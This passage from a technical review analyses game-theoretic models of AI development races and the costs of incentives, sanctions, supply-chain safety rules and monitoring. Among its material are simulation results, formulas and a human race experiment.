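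In another test, only a tenth of the hubs in DMS networks, chosen at random, were committed to safety, which may have meant just one or two developers. These developers also received outside support, as either acceleration or funding. Acceleration added $sB/W$ to a developer's payoff, with $s$ set to 2, which comes to 200 in a race of 100 rounds. Funding added 10 million, a thousand times the prize, to make sure that neighbours would want to copy the funded developers.

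Both kinds of support improved safety only slightly. Funding worked better when the disaster risk was low, and acceleration when the risk was high. An extra 200 adds little to the 3,060 that a hub with 60 safe neighbours already earns, but 10 million is enough to beat any competitor. The funding probably achieved so little because only a hub's direct neighbours can copy it, which also limited the effect of payments to hubs in the cooperation and fairness studies.

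This is the closest the study comes to a reward, but it set the amounts to test whether support could work at all. It did not look for the smallest sufficient payment or total the spending.

### No reward and no bill

The study and NI both target agents by degree, but NI's payments do not bind a hub to the desired behaviour. Cimpeanu and colleagues assume that hubs are committed to safety, which an investor would have to pay for, and their model includes no individual reward θ or total cost.

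Han's survey overstates the connection between the group's work on incentive costs and its work on AI safety. It describes the research as covering cost-efficient schemes for cooperation, fairness and AI safety, but none of the AI race results it presents includes an investor's costs. It lists the combined effect of incentives and complex networks in the AI race as future work.

Keeping a hub safe could be expensive if an investor had to make up what the hub loses by not cutting corners. As a rough calculation, take a safe hub with 60 safe neighbours in the short race at a risk of 0.5. It earns 3,060 per round, and if it cut corners it would earn 4,536 until its neighbours reacted. The investor would have to pay the difference of 1,476 per round, or 147,600 over 100 rounds, which is nearly 15 prizes. A developer with two links would need only 49 per round. The hub has more influence, but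 the payment it needs rises in proportion to its number of links.

However, developers in the model only copy neighbours that earn more than they do, without making this calculation. None of the hub's small neighbours earns close to 3,060, so the hub might stay safe without payment. Converting an unsafe hub costs more. If half of its 60 neighbours are safe, it earns about 3,416, while a safe neighbour with one other safe rival earns about 53. To make that neighbour worth copying, the investor would have to add more than 3,360 to its payoff in a single round, and the hub would still have to pick it for comparison.

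The cost of a committed hub could therefore be close to zero or many times the prize, depending on whether the hub is already safe and whether it imitates or calculates. The study does not narrow this range. A regulator could instead order hubs to be safe, but then the developers would bear the cost instead of the investor, and the regulator would have to monitor compliance.

### The policy conclusion

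Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could use inequality among firms and nations by intervening with a small, influential minority. They write that enforcing safety among a few highly connected developers can reduce race tensions in nearly all cases, without sacrificing innovation. They also suggest making networks more unequal as a way out of the race.

The researchers' simulations support the claim about influence, as long as payoffs add up across links. The claim about innovation conflicts with their results for long races, where a single committed hub usually ended risk-taking even when risk-taking was better for the developers. They acknowledge this in their results section, but in their discussion they call the benefits robust under uncertainty. If harm to the public also counts, ending risk-taking may be less of a loss than the model implies, but counting that harm would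 require a different measure of welfare.

The Next Web article advises governments to regulate the shortest races first, because regulation is more likely to stifle long ones. But hub commitments have more effect in long races, where, according to the article, regulation is least needed. One committed hub is usually enough there, while short races require more. A regulator who doesn't know how long a race will last therefore can't assume that committing one hub is a harmless precaution.

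*Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, a shorter summary by the same researchers, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, leaves out the committed developers. It claims only that unequal connections reduce the need for regulation, and it still recommends governance when the race is short or its length is uncertain. This claim is easier to defend because it does not depend on how much it costs to make a hub commit to safety.

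*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) questions how existing models represent the race. They mostly assume that the winner takes everything, although developers can also share safety benchmarks, test one another's systems or agree to distribute exceptional profits. If such arrangements make losing less damaging, committed hubs have less of a dilemma to solve. The review adds that these models leave out users, whose trust can affect how fast a developer is able to move.

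In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people play the game. They had 338 participants race in pairs for an average of nine rounds. The payoffs in each round matched the model's for $s = 1.5$ and no detection, and the winner received a prize of 100. The maximum disaster risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives predictions from an evolutionary version of this experiment, in which developers could also respond to their rival's last move. Unsafe choices were predicted to fall from 98% at the middle risk level to 2% at the highest, but the participants' choices did not differ significantly between those two levels. A language model that played the same game also did not match the prediction. When the instructions described a technology race, it chose safety every time at all three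 risk levels.

Participants responded more to their rivals. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after the rival had done so, and they also tended to be less safe when they had fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, which do not establish cause and effect, and the experiment had no network. But if companies react in the same way, a developer committed to safety could make its rivals safer without earning more than they do, because it would never give them an unsafe move to respond to. A hub would still reach the most rivals, and averaging payoffs over links would not remove this influence.

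## 2020 to 2026: rewards, sanctions and targeted rules for AI developers

The study of safety-committed hubs held some developers' behaviour fixed rather than giving them a reason to change it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added rewards and sanctions to the same race game, but in a fully mixed population where the developers themselves hand them out. A sanction might be a report to the media or a refusal to collaborate, and a reward might be shared knowledge or staff. Both change the recipient's speed, which decides who wins a short race, and both slow the giver. No money changes hands, so the study has no outside investor or total cost.

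### Sanctions

A sanctioner always works safely. After a rival works unsafely, the sanctioner gives up an amount $a$ of its own speed to reduce the rival's speed by $e$. Han and colleagues first analyse the case where $a = e$.

If the sanction removes all of the unsafe developer's speed, both developers stop before finishing the race. They earn almost nothing from each other, so the type that earns more against its own kind has the advantage. In a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, with $s = 1.5$, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones at any disaster risk above one third, so sanctioners have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

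A weaker sanction only delays the unsafe developer, which now needs $r = (W-a)/(s-a)$ rounds to win. Sanctioners then have the advantage when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s + 2W/r}.$$

(The paper prints $2Wr$ in place of $2W/r$, but its own derivation gives the fraction.) At $s = 1.5$ this works out as follows.

| Speed each side loses | Disaster risk above which sanctioners have the advantage |
|---|---|
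| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.125 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

The results in the middle rows depend on the model averaging payoffs per round. When each side loses 0.75, the unsafe developer takes about 132 rounds to win instead of 67 but still gets the full prize, so the delay hurts it only by lowering its average. If developers compared total payoffs for the whole race, a sanction that failed to stop the unsafe developer would make hardly any difference.

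Sanctions can also make developers too cautious, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose a safe developer reduces its own speed from 1 to 0.8 to cut an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The safe developer then wins and earns about 82 per round, compared with 1.5 for the rival. This gives safety the advantage even at a disaster risk of 0.1, where risk-taking is better for the developers. As in their earlier work, Han and colleagues count only the developers' payoffs and leave out harm to the public.

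Once no unsafe developers are left, safe developers that never sanction anyone earn exactly as much as sanctioners and may replace them by chance. Unsafe developers can then spread again.

### Rewards

A rewarder also works safely, and gives up $a$ of its own speed to add $e$ to the speed of a safe partner. Two rewarders therefore both move at $1 + e - a$, and they have the advantage over unsafe developers when

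$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1 + e - a}{3s}.$$

A reward helps only if it adds more speed than it takes away, but a sanction can help even when it slows the sanctioner as much as the rival. With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 3$, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

However, rewarders always lose to free-riders, the safe developers that accept rewards without giving any, because free-riders pull ahead and take the whole prize. Rewarders replace unsafe developers, free-riders replace rewarders, and unsafe developers replace free-riders. Rewarders are rare throughout this cycle, but they help safety spread. In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, except when giving a reward set the giver back a lot but helped the recipient considerably more.

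Unlike sanctions, rewards never suppressed beneficial risk-taking in these simulations. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the disaster risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. This advice may not hold for an outside investor. Peer rewards are harmless at low risk because free-riders drive out the developers who give them. An investor outside the race can't be driven out, so its rewards would continue, and the study does not show how lasting rewards would affect beneficial risk-taking.

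Han describes another remedy for over-regulation, which he developed with the same co-authors. Developers can pledge to work safely, and only those who break a pledge face sanctions. In their model, this greatly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone without reducing it where it was beneficial.

### Regulating the provider or the firms that build on it

Developers in the race game influence one another through imitation. A company that provides a general-purpose AI model influences other firms more directly, because its safety work carries over into every product they build on the model. Two recent studies compare rules for this upstream provider with rules for downstream firms.

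Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, start with one provider and one specialist, which adapts the provider's model for a particular use. The provider raises safety from zero to $x_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $x_1$. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, and the cost to each firm grows with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest case, if the provider gets a share $v$ of the revenue, the profits of the provider and the specialist are

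$$U_P = v x_1 - x_0^2, \qquad U_S = (1-v)x_1 - (x_1 - x_0)^2 .$$

Without regulation, the provider supplies $v/2$ and the specialist adds $(1-v)/2$, so final safety is 0.5 however they divide the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level for either firm, and a firm that would lose money can withdraw, which leaves both with nothing. If they split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

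| Minimum safety level | Provider supplies | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Provider 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Provider 0.50, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak rule for the specialist reduces safety because it lets the provider stop contributing. Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so if the provider did nothing, final safety would be only 0.25 and the provider would lose revenue. With a minimum of 0.49, the specialist has to reach that level even if the provider contributes nothing. The specialist still earns a tiny profit, so it stays in the market, and the provider receives half the revenue without doing any work.

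With equal shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way, and a lower one has no effect. A minimum slightly above 0.5 raises safety, but the provider contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, which leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that with these cost functions, whenever both firms get part of the revenue, some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires. Letting the firms renegotiate their shares does not prevent this. With a minimum of 0.49, the split that maximises their joint profit gives the provider about 88% of the revenue, and final safety is again 0.49.

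Regulating both firms can make both of them better off. Each firm gets only part of the revenue that its safety work produces, so each does too little. An informal agreement for the provider to aim for 0.5 and the specialist for 1 would not solve this. Once the provider had done its part, the specialist would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by continuing to 1. If it stopped, the provider's profit would fall to 0.125. A binding rule for both firms would keep the specialist from gaining by stopping early.

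Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. This model has one provider and several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider, which benefits from safety because it can charge more for access to a safer model. If the provider invests $n$ in safety training and a firm invests $k$, the firm's cumulative safety investment is $k + n^{\rho}$. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. Each firm has a target $k_m$ and makes up whatever is missing:

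$$k = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}).$$

A rule that requires less of the firms than $k_m$ therefore changes nothing. A stricter one raises safety without reducing the provider's investment.

Rules for the provider never reduce safety in this model either, but a weak rule may only shift investment from the firms to the provider. If the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5, a provider investment of 400 counts as 20, and each firm adds 80. If a regulator makes the provider invest 2,500, this counts as 50 and each firm cuts its own investment to 50, so the total is still 100. Safety rises only if the provider has to invest more than 10,000. A moderate requirement can still increase the industry's total profit, because one investment by the provider replaces separate investments by many firms. Without regulation, the provider may invest too little, since its fees capture only part of the value it creates for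 the firms.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and its lack of downstream competition, but the formulas suggest a more specific reason. Tsoy's firms make up for missing upstream work whether or not a rule requires it, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount whatever it receives, and does more only when a rule forces it to. Whether a weak downstream rule is dangerous therefore depends on what downstream firms would do voluntarily if the provider cut back, and neither study has data on this.

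Tsoy's results on subsidies bear most directly on whom to pay. While the firms are still investing in safety, only a subsidy to them raises final safety. A subsidy to the provider raises it only once the provider invests so much that the firms have stopped investing. The most influential party can therefore be the wrong one to pay, because the others respond by investing less. Tsoy does not calculate how much safety each subsidy would buy for a given sum. The model also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, and strict rules in it can drive the provider out of the market.

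### How people respond to rivals

Firms in the supply-chain models calculate their best response, while developers in the race models copy rivals that earn more. The 2026 race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence on whether people behave like those developers. Within a round, an unsafe choice always earned more than a safe one, so copying the higher earner and repeating the rival's last move often lead to the same choice. The two rules differ after a round in which the participant was unsafe and the rival was safe. The participant earned 2.4 and the rival 0.6, so someone who copies success should stay unsafe, while someone who reciprocates should switch to safe.

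The last column below gives the odds of an unsafe choice at an average race position, relative to the odds after both players chose safely. These figures come from one of the study's main regressions.

| Last round: own choice, rival's choice | Payoffs | Copying success predicts | Odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 1 and 1 | Safe | 1.0 |
| Safe, unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | Unsafe | 1.9 |
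| Unsafe, safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | Unsafe | 0.8 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 2 and 2 | Unsafe | 2.4 |

Participants who had just profited from a safe rival were no more likely to act unsafely than those who had just played a round in which both sides were safe. This is much more consistent with reciprocity than with copying success.

The strength of the reciprocity is less certain. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran a regression, planned in advance, that gives every pair its own baseline. In that regression, a rival's unsafe choice raises the odds that a previously safe participant turns unsafe by only about a third, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. But participants who had been unsafe against a safe rival were even more likely to turn safe, so copying success explains the choices no better here.

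The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, participants who were behind made more unsafe choices, but this result is significant only if the regression also includes the participant's first choice of the game. Among participants who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, however, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe.

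The authors also fitted a model in which whole strategies spread under the Fermi rule. In the best fit, β was only 0.01 and agents tried a random strategy 5% of the time. At that β, an agent that earns 50 less than another has about a 62% chance of copying it, whereas at the study's reference value of 2 it would be almost certain to copy. This suggests a weak response to payoffs, but the fit relies on only three numbers, the median rates of unsafe choices at the three risk levels.

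This does not rule out imitation among real developers. Each participant played a single race against one rival, so they could not compare results across races or copy a successful third party, as developers in the network model do. Replacing the participants with language models would not show whether real developers imitate each other either, since *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that different models respond to rivals differently.

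If developers reciprocate, a safe hub does not have to earn more than its neighbours, so the investor needs to pay it only enough to keep it safe. But the hub would also face pressure from every unsafe rival.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to pay or sanction AI developers according to their position in a network and add up the cost. The parts for one exist. Cimpeanu and colleagues supply the race on scale-free networks, and the work on cooperation and fairness supplies the incentive schemes and a way to compare their costs. A direct test could look like this:

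| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Networks | BA and DMS, 1,000 developers with four links on average |
| Races | Prize of 10,000, $s = 1.5$, lasting 100 or a million rounds |
| Disaster risks | From 0.1 to 0.9, including levels at which risk-taking is better for developers |
| Recipients | Safe developers chosen by POP, NEB or NI, or at random |
| Payments | A flat θ, or θ for each link |
| Sanctions | Fines on unsafe developers, chosen by the same rules |
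| Developers | Free to change behaviour, with and without a strategy that copies the rival's last move |
| Result | Lowest total cost at which 75%, 90% or 99% of developers are safe |

The simulations would also need a baseline without payments, since scale-free networks already make developers safer in many short races. Otherwise, the investor's payments might appear to produce safety that would have emerged without them.

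Both kinds of payment matter because the temptation to be unsafe grows with the number of links. A flat reward large enough to sway a developer with two links would barely affect a hub with sixty. With a payment per link, supporting that hub would cost the investor as much as supporting thirty of the small developers, so the test has to compare the two options at equal cost.

The rewards should also increase in small steps. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that badly chosen rewards can help defectors in scale-free networks, and an AI race might have a similar range of harmful payments. Finally, some runs should divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, and others should have all developers compete for one prize. These runs would test whether hubs are worth paying only when every link carries its own prize.

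## 2020 to 2026: what the cost figures leave out

The cost figures so far include only the money the investor pays out. They leave out what the agents earn, what the investor spends on monitoring them, how the agents react once they notice the payments, and who supplies the money.

### Social welfare instead of cost

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) replace the two goals of high cooperation and low spending with one, social welfare, which they define as the population's total payoff minus the investor's spending. The review *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2025) also warns against aiming for cooperation alone, because hidden costs often affect whether more cooperation brings more welfare.

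In the donation game, each cooperator pays $c$ to give others $B$, so $i$ cooperators add $i(B-c)$ to the total payoff. The investor spends θ on each cooperator, whose payoff rises by $a\theta$. The efficiency $a$ was always 1 in the earlier studies, where every unit spent reached the recipient. Social welfare is then

$$W_i = i(B-c) + ia\theta - i\theta = i\,[\,B-c-(1-a)\theta\,].$$

If $a = 1$, θ drops out, because the cooperators gain exactly what the investor loses. If $a = 0.8$, a fifth of every payment is lost. With $B = 2$ and $c = 1$, each cooperator creates a net gain of 1, and a reward of 5 would cancel it by losing 1 in the transfer. If $a$ is above 1, welfare grows without limit as θ rises, but an investor with a budget can't keep raising θ.

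*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to fines. A fine reduces welfare by the amount the investor pays to impose it plus the amount the defector loses. If both amounts are 1, each fine lowers welfare by 2.

### How far the best reward is from the cheapest

Both papers find the best θ by adding up $W_i$ over a whole contest between cooperation and defection, using the expected step counts from the earlier cost theory. The 2026 paper proves that the best reward is either zero or close to $-\delta/a$, where δ is the cooperators' disadvantage. For 100 agents with $B = 2$ and $c = 1$, the formulas give the following values. The last column is the share of time when everyone cooperates.

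| Efficiency $a$ | β | Cheapest reward for 90% cooperation | Welfare-maximising reward | Cooperation at that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 97% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 | almost none |

(The 2026 paper's formula for the smallest sufficient reward fails to divide δ by $a$. The table corrects this.)

The second row shows a problem with the welfare measure. Raising the reward from 1.02 to 1.25 saves money and makes cooperation almost permanent, but it lowers measured welfare by about a third. The measure covers only the steps in which cooperators and defectors coexist, so when a scheme quickly gets everyone to cooperate, it leaves out what they earn afterwards. Yet the population spends nearly all its time with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, when the investor pays nothing. If those periods counted,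 welfare would rise with every increase in cooperation, and the low rewards in the last two rows would no longer be best.

The same problem affects the comparison with fines. When rewards and fines are equally efficient and have the same effect on behaviour, the 2026 paper's condition implies that rewards give higher welfare in a population of 100 if at least about 9% of the money reaches the recipients. In most of the paper's examples, the best fine was zero. It was positive when the benefit of cooperation was set at 25 times its cost. But an investor who wants to maintain cooperation mostly deals with single defectors. With one defector among 100 agents, rewarding the cooperators loses part of 99 payments, while fining the defector harms one agent. By the same formulas, fines are then better for welfare unless more than 98% of the reward money reaches the recipients.

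### Welfare on a lattice and around hubs

The 2025 paper's lattice simulations included NEB with $n_C = 3$, which pays every exposed cooperator. Among the rewards that brought cooperation above 90%, the cheapest was about 2.6 and the welfare-maximising one about 3.0. Both are well below the 5.2 that Han and colleagues derived for deterministic imitation, so they probably come from simulations with stochastic imitation.

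The schemes rank differently on welfare than on cost. NEB with $n_C = 3$ was cheaper, but Nguyen and colleagues report the highest welfare when the investor paid every cooperator, as POP does with a threshold of 100%, at efficiencies of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At an efficiency of 1, agents receive exactly what the investor spends, so only their earnings from the game affect welfare. At 0.5, the result must depend on payments ending soon after everyone cooperates, because paying 10,000 cooperators 4.5 each for one round would reduce welfare by 22,500, more than half of the 40,000 they earn from one another.

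For POP, the cheapest reward also maximised welfare if the threshold was 100% and the efficiency was at most 1. At thresholds between 90% and 100%, some more expensive rewards gave higher welfare for about the same level of cooperation.

Neither paper covers hubs. Every agent on the lattice has four neighbours. In the 2026 model, everyone meets everyone and the investor offers all recipients the same amount. The 2026 paper leaves individual incentives to future work and cites *The hidden price of cooperation* (2025), by Cimpeanu, Song and Han, on incentives and welfare in networks.

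The payoffs of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma suggest how a welfare-maximising investor would act on a scale-free network. Converting a hub surrounded by defectors adds 1.8 per link to the total payoff each round, while converting a defector with three cooperating neighbours, typical of the defectors left in a BA network, adds only 0.6 in all. Such an investor has little reason to pursue the last defectors, and would rarely set the strict standards at which hub targeting does worst.

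In the Ultimatum Game, two unfair (LL) agents together earn as much as two fair ones, so an investor who looks only at total payoff has no reason to pay for fairness. An investor who cares about fairness also needs to measure how evenly agents share the money.

### The cost of watching

NEB requires far more information than NI, but Cimpeanu and colleagues do not estimate the cost of gathering it. Readers can use their fairness study to calculate how high that cost would have to be to change the ranking.

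In BA networks, reaching 90% fairness cost 30,390 less under NEB than when the investor paid hubs chosen by degree (112,870 against 143,260). Suppose it costs $m$ to check one agent's behaviour in one round. The NEB investor has to check all 2,000 agents, while the hub investor checks only the 14 it has selected. If both do so for 500 rounds, NEB needs 993,000 more checks, and it loses its advantage when

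$$m > \frac{30{,}390}{993{,}000} \approx 0.031 .$$

An agent with four links earns 2 a round when everyone is fair, and targeting hubs becomes cheaper once monitoring costs only about 1.5% of that income.

The result depends on how long the NEB investor must monitor agents. NEB payments end early, and the investor might monitor less once fairness has spread. The table is based on the assumption that the hub investor still checks its selected agents for 500 rounds.

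| Rounds of monitoring under NEB | Break-even cost per check, 90% fair | Break-even cost per check, 99% fair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 133 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 0.031 | 0.41 |

At the 90% standard, a modest cost of continuous monitoring is enough to favour targeting hubs. At 99%, the cost per check has to be about 13 times as high, even if NEB monitors everyone for the whole run. Information costs therefore strengthen the case for targeting hubs, but at strict standards they are enough to favour it only if monitoring is expensive and lasts a long time.

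Cimpeanu and colleagues likewise expect the cost of information to grow with the number of agents observed. They suggest that an investor can examine a few hubs closely and apply looser criteria to many leaves. Having only a few hubs to examine is less of an advantage if the investor ranks them by eigenvector centrality, which requires a map of the whole network.

Checking agents' behaviour may also get harder as a scheme succeeds. Both schemes in this comparison reward fair responders, who reject low offers. Once nobody makes low offers, the investor can't tell fair responders from agents who would accept anything. This is a bigger problem for the hub investor, which is still paying at that point.

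### Agents who notice the scheme

In all these simulations, agents respond to the payoffs around them without knowing why some are higher. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that real people might notice the scheme and change their behaviour to qualify for rewards or avoid sanctions. They cite an earlier model of agents who respond to threats.

The model in *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) has no outside investor. Agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Some cooperators are punishers, who give up some of their own payoff to impose a loss on anyone who defects against them. Signalling punishers also give up some payoff to advertise the punishment. Plain defectors ignore the signal, but fearful defectors cooperate with any punisher whose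 signal they have seen and defect against everyone else.

The table shows the row player's payoffs in a very large population when punishing costs 1, the punished agent loses 3 and signalling costs 1. It leaves out the first meeting, in which a fearful defector has not yet seen the signal.

| | Signalling punisher | Plain defector | Fearful defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling punisher | 1 | −3 | 1 |
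| Plain defector | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fearful defector | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Signalling lowers punishers' earnings against plain defectors and brings them no benefit. Ordinary punishers earn more than plain defectors once they make up over half of the population, but signalling punishers have to exceed three fifths. At a share of 55%, for example, signallers average −0.8 and plain defectors −0.55. The paper wrongly treats this higher threshold as a slight advantage for signallers.

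Signalling works because of the fearful defectors. They avoid the fines, so they do better than plain defectors wherever there are punishers. But they earn nothing from one another, so signalling punishers then outperform them. Even a few signallers can start to spread if more than three quarters of the defectors are fearful.

The savings can be large. In a population of 100, a signaller who meets 99 fearful defectors punishes the first and then cooperates with the other 98, for a total payoff of 95. An ordinary punisher who meets 99 plain defectors has to punish all of them, for a total of −198.

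Cimpeanu and Han simulated populations of 100 in which everyone played everyone else, and averaged the results of 500 runs of 10,000 generations each. Without signalling, punishment raised cooperation only if it cost the defector more than three times what it cost the punisher. When signalling cost just 0.01, cooperation was close to 50% even if punishment cost the punisher more than the defector. It reached about 70% once the defector's loss was at least one and a half times the punisher's cost.

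Signalling also kept punishers from dying out. Without signalling, plain cooperators often replaced punishers, which left the population open to new defectors. Fearful defectors exploited plain cooperators but not signallers, so signallers had the advantage.

With severe punishments, the average payoff was about 75 with low-cost signalling and −25 without it, compared with 99 if everybody cooperated. But average payoffs fell sharply when punishing cost more than 2. High-cost signals could raise cooperation while lowering welfare, and they did not improve cooperation where punishment was already highly efficient.

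An investor who advertises its sanctions might similarly need fewer of them. If agents notice only what happens to their neighbours, sanctioning a hub would warn the most agents, which would favour hub targeting. Cimpeanu and Han did not test this, since their model has no network. They also assume honest signals, so nobody saves money by advertising punishments that never happened.

Agents who understand a reward scheme can also exploit it, and NEB looks the most vulnerable. On the lattice with $n_C = 3$ and a reward of 5.2, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4. If one neighbour defects, it earns 3 from the others plus the reward, or 8.2. The defector earns 7.2 instead of 4, so the defector and its four neighbours all gain from the defection. Together they earn 20 more per round, which costs the investor 20.8. If agents only imitated, the defector would copy a richer neighbour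 and the arrangement would end, but agents who knew the rule might maintain it.

NI does not have this weakness, because a hub's eligibility doesn't depend on what its neighbours do. But agents could add superficial connections to qualify. A hub could also threaten to defect unless the investor pays it more, and the threat is credible if the scheme relies on only ten agents. Strategic reactions are therefore a clearer argument against NEB than for targeting hubs.

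### Who pays into the budget

The investor's money comes from outside the population in all these models. If the agents had to supply it, each would benefit from the scheme but would do better by leaving the others to pay. Cimpeanu and colleagues call this a second social dilemma and list possible solutions from other work, including punishing those who don't contribute, democratic decisions and prior commitments, but do not model any of these solutions.

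In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) include part of the funding in their model. Pairs of firms can agree in advance to adopt different technologies, and they share the cost of arranging the agreement. A fixed outside budget pays for rewarding firms that keep the agreement and fining those that break it. Rewards led to more coordination than fines at every budget size tested, but no firm had to decide whether to fund either.

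An equal levy on all agents would not change the results of the imitation models, because agents compare payoffs and an amount subtracted from everyone cancels out. But the agents may be unable to afford it. In the fairness simulations on BA networks, NEB needs up to 56,000 in the first round. The 2,000 agents have about 4,000 links, each worth at most 1 a round, so the whole population can earn at most about 4,000 a round, a fourteenth of that amount. An NEB investor would need savings or a loan. Cimpeanu and colleagues recognise that schemes with large rewards need a lot of initial funding.

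Paying ten hubs to reach 75% fairness costs at most about 0.09 per agent per round. The population could afford that from its income, which is a reason to target hubs.

However, the agents may be less willing to pay the levy. When everyone is fair, a leaf with two links earns 1 a round, so the levy of 0.09 takes 9% of its income. A hub with 90 links earns 45 and pays the same 0.09, but receives 17.78 if it is one of the ten hubs the investor pays. The levy also has to continue for as long as the investor keeps paying the hubs. A tax of about 4.5% of each agent's income would be easier to defend.

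Fines could help fund the scheme, but these models count them only as an expense. If the investor could collect what the defector loses, fining a rich defecting hub would bring in more than fining a leaf. This income would shrink as the scheme succeeded, leaving less to pay for monitoring when defectors were hardest to find.
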